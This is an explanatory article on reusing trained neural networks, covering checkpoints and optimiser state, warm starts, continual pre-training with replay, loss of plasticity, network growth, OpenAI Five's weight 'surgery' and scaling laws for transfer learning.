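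Deleted reasoning also explains much of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, which ARC Prize published on the same day in September 2026. The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. At the reasoning setting that produced 99.9%, it scored only 54.8% in the standard harness. The harness therefore made a difference of 45.1 points at that setting, compared with 37.2 points between the best scores.

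The harness also affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Across six reasoning settings, from none to maximum, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the one that preserved reasoning. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the run at the maximum setting from $26,100 to about $17,300, probably because the model had less work to repeat.

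It is debatable whether the higher score is a fair measure of the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a rule that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet made in response to an earlier dispute. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By that rule, preserving a model's reasoning is fair because it gives the model no information about the games.

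### A copy compared with a second training run

Training the same network again changes far more than copying it does. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained with the same code, settings and collection of text but different seeds. They trained 45 models and added 5 existing ones, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

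Models of the same size usually got similar scores on multiple-choice tests but often chose different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5 by the end of training. Kappa is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of them. An exact copy would agree with the original on all but a few questions, where two answers score almost equally and rounding might change the choice.

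Two of the 50 training runs, both at the largest size, had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Someone who repeats a training run once could get a similar result. The study only covered models with up to 410 million weights, and much larger models may behave differently.

Models with similar test scores can differ in ways that matter later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The taxi fare network's training was underspecified when it used a single ride, because two different tariffs fitted that ride equally well. The paper argues that people often treat models with equal test performance as equivalent, although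 they can behave very differently in real use. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* adds that behaviour can vary even from one training run to the next.

Safety testers have a strong reason to distinguish copies from retrained models. A dangerous flaw found in one model is almost certainly present in every exact copy of its weights. A model retrained with a different random seed might not have that flaw, or might have one the testers never saw, so it needs its own tests. Simply averaging the two models' weights also won't combine their strengths, because each training run arranges what it learns differently.

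### When knowledge depends on one device

Everything so far assumes that the weights can be read out and copied exactly. Digital computers allow this because they use energy and carefully made circuits to keep every 0 and 1 distinct. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, questioned whether learning machines need this precision.

An analogue chip can store a weight as the conductance of a component, which measures how easily current flows through that component. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. If several components share a wire, their currents add up. The circuit therefore multiplies and adds without the thousands of transistors a digital chip uses to do so, and potentially with much less energy.

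Copied settings can behave differently on another analogue device because no two components are exactly alike. Suppose an analogue version of the taxi network has a component that delivers 5% more than its setting. Training on that device would bring the setting for kilometres to about 1.905, because 1.905 × 1.05 gives the correct 2 euros. On a second device, the same component might deliver 10% less than its setting. Copying 1.905 to that device would give a price of about 1.71 euros per kilometre, and a ride of 6 km and 20 minutes would be priced at 20.29 euros instead of 22, even if the other component were perfect.

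An engineer could measure and correct one such error, but Hinton had in mind cheap devices with enormous numbers of unknown irregularities, including in their wiring. The settings each device learned would be useful only on that device, and the knowledge would be lost when it broke. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Ordinary digital models are immortal because the same weights can run on a new machine after the old one fails.

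Mortal computation needs a learning method other than backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight affects the loss. Backpropagation requires an exact description of the network's calculations, which nobody would have for an irregular device. Hinton's method runs the network on real and false data, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. In his tests on handwritten digits, one network reached an error rate of about 1.4%, similar to backpropagation, but needed about three times as many passes through the data. These were small experiments on digital computers, so they don't show that the method would work for a large language model on an irregular chip.

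Another device could still learn to imitate a mortal model from examples of its outputs, but it would need its own training. Mortal models would also lack an advantage that Hinton sees in digital copies, which can pool what they learn by sharing weight changes.

Engineers working on analogue chips for language models are mostly trying to avoid this outcome. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary language models lost too much accuracy in simulations of analogue hardware's noise and limited precision. They trained the models further while adding random noise to the weights, so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. After this training, Phi-3-mini and a Llama model with about a billion weights performed about as well under simulated analogue noise as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results.

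Because this extra training prepares a model for a general pattern of noise rather than the particular errors of one chip, the developer can do it once, on digital machines, and then load the same weights onto many analogue chips. Each chip would hold a slightly different approximation of the weights, but the original file would survive if a chip failed.

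## Continuing training from an earlier checkpoint

Developers load an old checkpoint and train further either to resume a run that stopped because a chip failed or to teach something new to a model that finished training long ago. Resuming a run as if it had never stopped is routine, but it requires much more than the weights. New training can start from the weights alone, though its outcome is harder to predict.

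### Resuming an interrupted run

The training program in the taxi example moved each weight by its rate times a fixed step size, also called the learning rate. Large networks usually need a more elaborate optimiser, the rule that turns these rates into changes to the weights. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent rates and one of their squares. It divides the average rate by the square root of the average square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times the result. If a weight's recent rates were all about 10, the result is close to 1 and the weight moves by almost the full learning rate. If they alternated between 10 and −10, the average rate is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves.

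These averages make up the optimiser state. Without them, Adam has only one gradient per weight to use on its first step, so it moves every weight by the full learning rate, including weights that had almost settled, and the loss jumps.

The optimiser state takes up more space than the weights. A common set-up stores a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights alongside the 16-bit ones, and each of the Adam optimiser's two running averages takes another 32 bits per weight.

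| Stored in the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | For 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 64 GB |
| 32-bit weights | 4 | 128 GB |
| Adam's average of the rates | 4 | 128 GB |
| Adam's average of the squared rates | 4 | 128 GB |
| Total | 14 | 448 GB |

The checkpoint is therefore seven times the size of the file needed to run the model. A developer could save a little space by leaving out the 16-bit weights and rounding the 32-bit ones again after loading.

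The program also has to restore its place in the data. If a run stops after 2 of its 5 trillion tokens and resumes from the beginning of the data, the remaining 3 trillion tokens of training will repeat the first 2 trillion and never reach the last 2 trillion. The program also needs the number of completed steps, because the learning rate usually changes on a schedule during the run. The checkpoint must also include the state of the random number generator, which affects details such as the order of the examples.

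With all of this, a resumed run can match an uninterrupted one to the last bit, provided the machines also add numbers in the same order.

People who publish models usually leave out the optimiser state. Outsiders can run such a model and train it further, but they can't resume the original run exactly.

### When a warm start gives a worse model

A warm start is training that begins from already trained weights instead of random ones. Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that this can make the resulting model worse, even though the old weights already contain much of what it needs and should save training time.

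"On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training" compares two 18-layer image networks. The first, warm-started network was trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it stopped improving, and then on the whole collection. The second started with random weights and was trained on the whole collection from the beginning. Both fitted their training images equally well, but when trained with the Adam optimizer, the warm-started network classified only 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the second. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the gap almost vanished.

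Even a few passes through the first half of the data caused damage. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some closed the gap. But with those settings, the networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights.

Part of the problem seems to be that a warm-started network already fits the old images, so they change the weights much less than the new images do. Ash and Adams' remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training.

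Shrinking the weights of a simple network makes its answers less confident without changing them. Suppose a network with three layers and no constant terms gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 2, which corresponds to a 95% probability of "cat". Multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6 once for each layer, or by 0.216 in total. The scores become 1.08 and 0.43, and the probability of "cat" falls to 66%. The network still picks "cat", but its loss on the old images is now large enough for those images to influence training again.

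In a test where 1,000 new images arrived at a time, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size gave the same accuracy as training from scratch each time and made training much faster. Warm starts without shrinking still helped when new data was scarce, as it usually is in fine-tuning.

The models in these experiments trained on the same images hundreds of times, without the learning-rate schedules that developers normally use. Language models typically train on most of their pre-training data only once. This may be one reason continued training has worked better for them.

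### Raising the learning rate and replaying old data

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pre-training so that the weights settle towards the end. A common schedule raises the rate quickly to a maximum, then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the maximum. If training continues from the final checkpoint at this low rate, the weights change slowly and the model learns little from new data. Raising the rate speeds up learning but can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of ability on the old data.

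Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested a remedy for both problems. They raised the learning rate to its original maximum, lowered it again over the new run, and mixed some old data into the new, a technique called replay. Replayed tokens took the place of new ones, so replay didn't add to the computation. They also reset the optimiser state, as anyone starting from published weights would normally have to do.

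In the harder of their two main tests, the team first trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection. The model reached a loss of 2.17 on the Pile. They then trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mostly German, with different amounts of replay. They also trained a fresh model on all 500 billion tokens together.

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
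|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Continued, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| Continued, 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Continued, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Fresh model, all data | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell from about 11% to under 3%. Replaying 25% raised that probability to almost 10% and made the model only slightly worse at German. On average, this model did as well as the one trained from scratch. For someone who already had the English model, the update took 40% as much computation as retraining.

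The other test moved from the Pile to SlimPajama, a newer English collection, and included a model with about 10 billion weights. Continuing with 5% replay gave that model an average loss of 1.89, compared with 1.87 for full retraining on twice as many tokens. The average benchmark scores were also close, at 47.7% and 48.0%. However, similar averages don't guarantee similar abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained one 37.8%, when guessing would give about 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited training data caused this gap. They ran each experiment once, and most of the experiments covered only a single change of data.

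Raising the learning rate causes some forgetting by itself. When the team raised it and continued training on the Pile, with no new kind of data, the loss still went up by as much as 0.1 before it came down. The corresponding rise with SlimPajama was 0.35.

A developer can avoid this by holding the learning rate at a moderate, constant level for most of pre-training. To release a model, the developer copies the checkpoint and lowers the learning rate only for the copy. Later training continues from the original checkpoint, whose rate never fell. In tests on three equal portions of SlimPajama, this worked about as well as repeated cosine schedules, but the tests didn't include a change of data.

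DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used a similar method on a much larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the company took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before its learning rate had decayed and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

### What later work has added

More recent experiments support replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. A model with 99 million weights finished with an English loss of 4.70 without replay, 4.03 with 25% replay and 3.60 with 50%. A model with 560 million weights and no replay finished at 4.20, so 25% replay reduced the small model's final English loss more than making the model over five times larger did.

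A small amount of replay can be enough to keep particular facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) tested this with biographies and found that 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of what the model had learned in pre-training.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It also cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general data let models learn the new task with up to 2.06 times less data. However, replay did not make up for leaving specialist data out of the original pre-training. Models trained on this data early kept their advantage at every level of replay.

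Someone who continues training another company's open-weight model often can't replay the original training data, because the company hasn't published it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the model itself could generate a substitute. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continued training in industry, warns that such text can drift in quality and may contain invented material.

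Other recent work shows that the checkpoint with the best scores is not always the best one to keep for further training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that lowering the learning rate improves a model's scores at the end of pre-training but makes it adapt less well afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that very long pre-training can make a model more fragile to later changes in its weights, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), models forgot more during fine-tuning the longer they had been pre-trained.

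Some developers now plan for continued training from the start. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on consumer graphics chips with an open-ended learning-rate schedule, because the mix of data may change after the first planned run. The learning rate decays only at the end, in a long, controlled phase.

Thomson, a model from the information company Thomson Reuters, is a much larger recent example. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that could already follow instructions and reason, and updated all of its weights with an emphasis on legal, tax and news work. The final run took three weeks, and the team estimates that its chips cost less than $450,000. That is about 1% of the whole project's cost of about $40 million, which includes staff, experts and earlier experiments.

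In the company's own tests, Thomson averaged 78.5%, up from 73.0% for Qwen3.5. About a third of this gain came from a single test of political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5% to 97.3%. Scores on a set of tasks for legal agents rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. The coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, and factuality and robustness also declined. Chen and colleagues say forgetting was almost completely eliminated, which fits the average better than it fits these three declines.

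### Losing the ability to learn

A network can remember its old tasks and still have trouble learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the team then tested it on new pictures of both. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

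The networks got up to 88% of the pictures right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 classes, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end it was 5% less accurate.

The team found that many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost always output zero. In a common type of network, a unit that outputs zero for every example has no effect on the loss, so training does not adjust its weights to reduce the loss. The unit stays dormant, and all new learning happens in the rest of the network.

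Dohare and colleagues' solution, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny proportion of the least-used units at each step. This kept the networks learning over thousands of tasks. Keeping the weights small and using shrink and perturb also helped, but several popular techniques, including Adam, made the problem worse.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested whether language models would behave the same way. The researchers trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser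 before each language, so stale averages could not explain the results.

All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. The decline started later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. The slowdown also appeared when all the languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of data are not the only cause.

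Giving a model new random weights restores its ability to learn, or plasticity, but erases what it knew. In *FIRE* (2026), language models reset this way did no better than models that continued training, even though the continuing models had lost plasticity. The paper's own method, which changes the old weights more selectively, better balanced keeping old knowledge with learning new material.

Nobody has measured how many rounds of training a model with hundreds of billions of weights can go through before this becomes a practical problem. DeepSeek-V2 and Thomson show that large models can still learn a great deal in one further round, but not what would happen after twenty.

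### Growing a trained network

Continued training normally keeps the same architecture. If a developer adds a layer or widens an existing one, the old tensors no longer fit the new network. Jiang and colleagues describe how companies can upgrade a model either by starting from the old weights or by training a new version afresh and carrying over only the data, software and training methods. A compromise is to build a larger network that initially computes exactly the same function as the old one.

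The simplest case is adding a new input. Someone could add the number of suitcases to the taxi network with a weight of 0. Every prediction would stay the same at first, and training could then raise the weight if suitcases affected the fare.

The Net2Net method widens a network by duplicating units. For example, a network might have one input and two hidden units, A and B. A multiplies the input by 2, B subtracts 1 from it, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is 3A + 4B, so an input of 2 gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 16.

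To widen this network to three units, the developer copies A and halves the output weight of both A and its copy from 3 to 1.5. The output is now 1.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 4 + 4 × 1, which is still 16. The output also stays the same for any other input, because the two copies together contribute what A contributed alone. If the copies stayed identical, training would change them in the same way and the extra unit would be useless, so the developer adds a little noise to one of them to let them develop differently.

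Upcycling uses the same idea to turn an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The developer copies the dense model's block into every expert. If the router chooses two experts and gives them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, their combined output matches the original block's, because both experts produce the same result and the shares add up to 1. During further training, different tokens go to different experts, and the copies gradually specialise.

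The new model has many more weights but uses only some of them for each token. Suppose a dense model has 3 billion weights, 2 billion of them in the blocks that become experts. With eight experts per layer, the new model has 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 billion weights. If two experts per layer are active for each token, it uses 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 billion of them.

Jiang and colleagues also describe methods that split the dense block into several smaller experts instead of copying it. LLaMA-MoE, for example, turned a dense LLaMA model into a mixture of experts and then continued its pre-training. When a router uses only some of the pieces of a split block, the output changes immediately, and further training has to recover the lost quality.

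### OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI combined most of these techniques in one long project. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight each other. Each hero on OpenAI Five's team was controlled by a copy of the same network, which had about 159 million weights. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

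The training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the team changed the network and the information it received, and the game's publisher changed the rules. Starting again after every change would have been too expensive, so the team converted the old weights to fit each new design, a process they called surgery. Where possible, the new network gave every action exactly the same probability as the old one. Some changes to the game made an exact match impossible, so the team settled for an approximation.

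The team performed more than twenty surgeries and made many unsuccessful attempts. Surgery let them move OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the champions. Saved checkpoints were also useful when something went wrong. Because of restarts and returns to earlier versions, only 180 days of training in the ten-month project counted towards the final agent.

After the match, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final design from the start. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

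| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights, then over twenty surgeries | Random weights, final design |
| Computation, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Approximate number of operations | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |

A petaflop/s-day is the computation done by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it.

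Rerun could use the final design only because ten months of work on OpenAI Five had produced it, so it doesn't prove that the team should have started afresh after each change. Twenty runs of Rerun's size would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, almost four times as much as the original project. Berner and colleagues estimate that those runs would have taken 40 months, at two months each. But the dates the paper gives for Rerun are less than four weeks apart, which would bring the total down to about 17 months. The team also says it would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a new run.

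The comparison shows that an agent can keep its skill through every change and still end up weaker than one trained from scratch. OpenAI Five levelled off below Rerun, and the paper doesn't establish why. Loss of plasticity is a plausible explanation. OpenAI Five learned with the PPO algorithm, and when Dohare and colleagues used PPO to teach a simulated ant to walk, its performance collapsed during long training even though the task stayed the same. But OpenAI Five had also spent months learning under older rules and with settings that the team later improved, and a single rerun can't separate these causes.

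When a project's design changes every two weeks, continuing from the latest checkpoint saves a great deal of computation and means there is always a skilled agent to test. Once the design has settled, training once from scratch may be worth the extra computation.

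## How much earlier training saves on a new task

People who start from a trained model often want it to do a task it wasn't trained on. Transfer learning means using what a model learned from one task or dataset to learn another with less data or computation.

Suppose a second city charges the same 50 cents per taxi minute as the first but a different price per kilometre. An untrained network needs at least two rides to work out both prices, because many pairs of prices fit a single ride. A network trained on the first city's fares already has the right price per minute, so it needs only one ride. If a ride of 4 km and 10 minutes costs 17 euros, the minutes account for 5 euros and the distance for the other 12, so each kilometre costs 3 euros.

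This saving is called the effective data transferred, meaning the extra data from the new task that a fresh model of the same size would need to match the pre-trained one. Earlier training can also make a model worse at the new task, which is known as negative transfer. For example, if the second city charged 1 euro per minute, the same ride would cost 22 euros, and a network that kept its old price per minute would estimate the price per kilometre at 4.25 euros instead of 3.

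### Which layers carry over

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested which parts of an image network work on new classes of object. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves of about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They copied the first few layers of one network into a new network and froze them so training couldn't change them. They gave the remaining layers random weights and trained them on the other half of the classes.

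The first two layers worked almost perfectly on the new classes. The first layer responds to edges and patches of colour, which appear in nearly every photograph. Copying a third layer reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four or more reduced it more.

Part of this loss would have occurred even without new classes. Accuracy also fell when the team froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on the original classes, especially with four or five layers frozen. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and new upper layers couldn't recover that fit while the lower ones stayed fixed.

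When the copied layers were trained as well, the loss of accuracy disappeared. These networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the target half, even though that half was large. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because networks trained for just as long on one half alone didn't improve in the same way. Frozen layers transferred less well when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

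### Measuring the saving in data

Developers of language models usually copy the whole network, so they need to know how much data the copy saves. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured this for models learning Python code. It compared models trained only on Python with models trained first on either ordinary text or an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. Model size and Python dataset size each varied about ten-thousandfold.

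The team measured each pre-trained model's loss on unseen Python and worked out how much Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to reach that loss. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. The other three numbers come from fitting the law to the measurements.

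| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million weights, pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the law gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 140 million characters, roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for this case, so the law can be wrong by a factor of two for an individual model.

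The multiple falls quickly as the fine-tuning data grows:

| Python for fine-tuning | Transferred from text | Transferred from text and code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 140 million (470 times) | 550 million (1,800 times) |
| 3 million | 220 million (72 times) | 680 million (230 times) |
| 30 million | 330 million (11 times) | 850 million (28 times) |

The law applies only when the amount of Python is at most a tenth of what a model would need to bring its loss within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. The bottom row therefore holds only if a model of this size would need at least 300 million characters to get that close.

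Larger models gain more from the same pre-training. For models pre-trained on text and then trained on Python code, making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data transferred by about 2.4, roughly as much as using a hundred times more Python code. Models trained from scratch on a small amount of Python code stopped improving as they grew, because the data limited them.

The pre-training text might already have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as fresh models would have done with an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. The team therefore added that much Python to the pre-training data. If hidden Python had explained the result, the addition should have doubled the effective data, but it increased it 4.5 times. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that most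 of the effect was real transfer. But the test doesn't rule out a smaller hidden amount. If Python in the mix counts in proportion to its quantity, a hidden share of about 0.09% would also produce a 4.5-fold increase.

The team studied only one target, Python, and used training settings chosen for models trained from scratch on ordinary text. Other pairs of tasks could have very different coefficients, or not follow the law at all.

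### What more pre-training can't replace

Because this law leaves out the amount of pre-training, it can't show whether enough of it would make task data unnecessary. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned 15 checkpoints from the pre-training of one model with 2.8 billion weights. He used five kinds of data, in amounts he gives as 10 to 1,100 tokens, and fitted another law to the resulting losses:

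L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

L is the loss on the new data, p is the number of pre-training steps, and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited fine-tuning data. The exponents are separate from those in the Python law. As pre-training continues, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero but G stays the same. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce its contribution to the loss.

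| Fine-tuning data | G | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

By the last checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, the fitted pre-training term for the encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05, so even unlimited further pre-training could reduce the sum in brackets only from 2.62 to 2.57. A developer could get the same improvement with about 17% more fine-tuning data, since (2.62 ÷ 2.57)^(1/0.123) ≈ 1.17. The small gain from pre-training makes sense, because general text doesn't contain invented facts about a fictional universe.

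The same calculation for the mathematics papers gives about 40 times as much fine-tuning data. The factor is so large partly because extra papers lower the loss very slowly, so matching even a small improvement takes a great many of them. It is also very uncertain, because Barnett's 95% confidence interval for this gap includes zero, and without a gap the saving would have no limit.

General training will therefore be enough for every task only if the gaps are close to zero or shrink as models grow. Barnett thinks larger models may well have smaller gaps, but he tested only one size. The gaps also don't simply measure similarity, since the genome's gap is smaller than the statistics textbook's even though DNA looks nothing like English. Barnett argues that the genome has little structure for a model to learn, so pre-training can't leave much of it out.

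A budget is also usually better spent on more pre-training when the gap is small and on collecting task data when it is large. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that on several image tasks, the amount of pre-training data affected results most, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. Those tasks seem closer to Barnett's mathematics papers than to his fictional encyclopedia.

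### When a fresh model catches up

A fresh model with enough task data may do as well as a pre-trained one, even when pre-training helps at first. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this on COCO, a collection of photographs used to train networks to find and label objects. They compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights, scoring both by average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

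| COCO training images | Pre-trained | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

After a common training schedule on the full COCO collection, networks trained from scratch scored 36.8 and pre-trained networks scored 40.3. The networks trained from scratch caught up only when their schedule was about three times as long, which made the total computation roughly comparable once the pre-trained networks' ImageNet stage was counted. With 3,500 images or fewer, the networks trained from scratch fell far behind. Adjusting the settings for 1,000 images raised their score only to 5.4.

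Medical images gave a similar result. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. They measured the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. With about 200,000 photographs, a standard network called ResNet-50 reached 96.7% after ImageNet pre-training and 96.4% without it. With 5,000 photographs, it reached 94.6% and 92.2%.

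Much of that larger gap came from the size of the network. A network with about a third as many weights scored 93.6% on the 5,000 photographs without pre-training and 93.9% with it. Some of the benefit came from the typical sizes of the pre-trained weights, since starting with random weights of the same typical sizes, without the learned patterns, also made training much faster.

Hernandez and colleagues found that pre-training sometimes hurt performance. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, their models with a million weights reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when pre-trained. The pre-trained models couldn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needed. The team calls this ossification, because the weights seem to have hardened and no longer adapt well to new data. It resembles the warm-start problem that Ash and Adams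 found in image networks. Better training settings might have fixed it, but the team didn't investigate that.

More recently, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in much larger models. In *ATLAS*, they trained language models with 2 billion weights on one language at a time, starting some from a checkpoint already trained on many languages and others from random weights. The pre-trained models led at first, but the fresh ones overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This comparison favors the pre-trained models, because it doesn't count their earlier training. Few developers who adapt a model will reach the crossover. Post-training the smaller Olmo 3 model, for example, took 45 billion tokens.

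The crossover comes later in larger models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach it grows with the number of weights to the power 1.65, so doubling a model's size raises the number of training tokens needed by about 57%. They print this formula with two constants, about 10.3 million and 1.1 million. Only the smaller one agrees with their measurements, and it puts the crossover at 206 billion tokens for a model with 2 billion weights.

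When a model learned two languages at once, related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, but Urdu and Pashto showed strong negative transfer with every other language in the comparison. Outside closely related pairs, one language could help another without getting help in return.

Unlike ossification, which leaves models learning too little from new data, the catastrophic overtraining mentioned earlier makes them lose too much of what they already learned. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before fine-tuning. In smaller test models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights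 did more damage the longer the models had been pre-trained. A model with 7 billion weights, pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, didn't show the drop after fine-tuning.

### Robots

Recording demonstrations on real robots is slow and expensive, so developers have a strong reason to want transfer. Recent studies have found savings, though much smaller ones than Hernandez and colleagues found with very little Python. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), a robot model pre-trained on about 2,000 hours of data from simulated kitchens needed roughly a third as many demonstrations of the target tasks to match a model trained only on those tasks. Pre-training therefore replaced about twice as many demonstrations as the model used for fine-tuning. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, also found that robots pre-trained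 on many tasks learned complex new ones with a fraction of the data.

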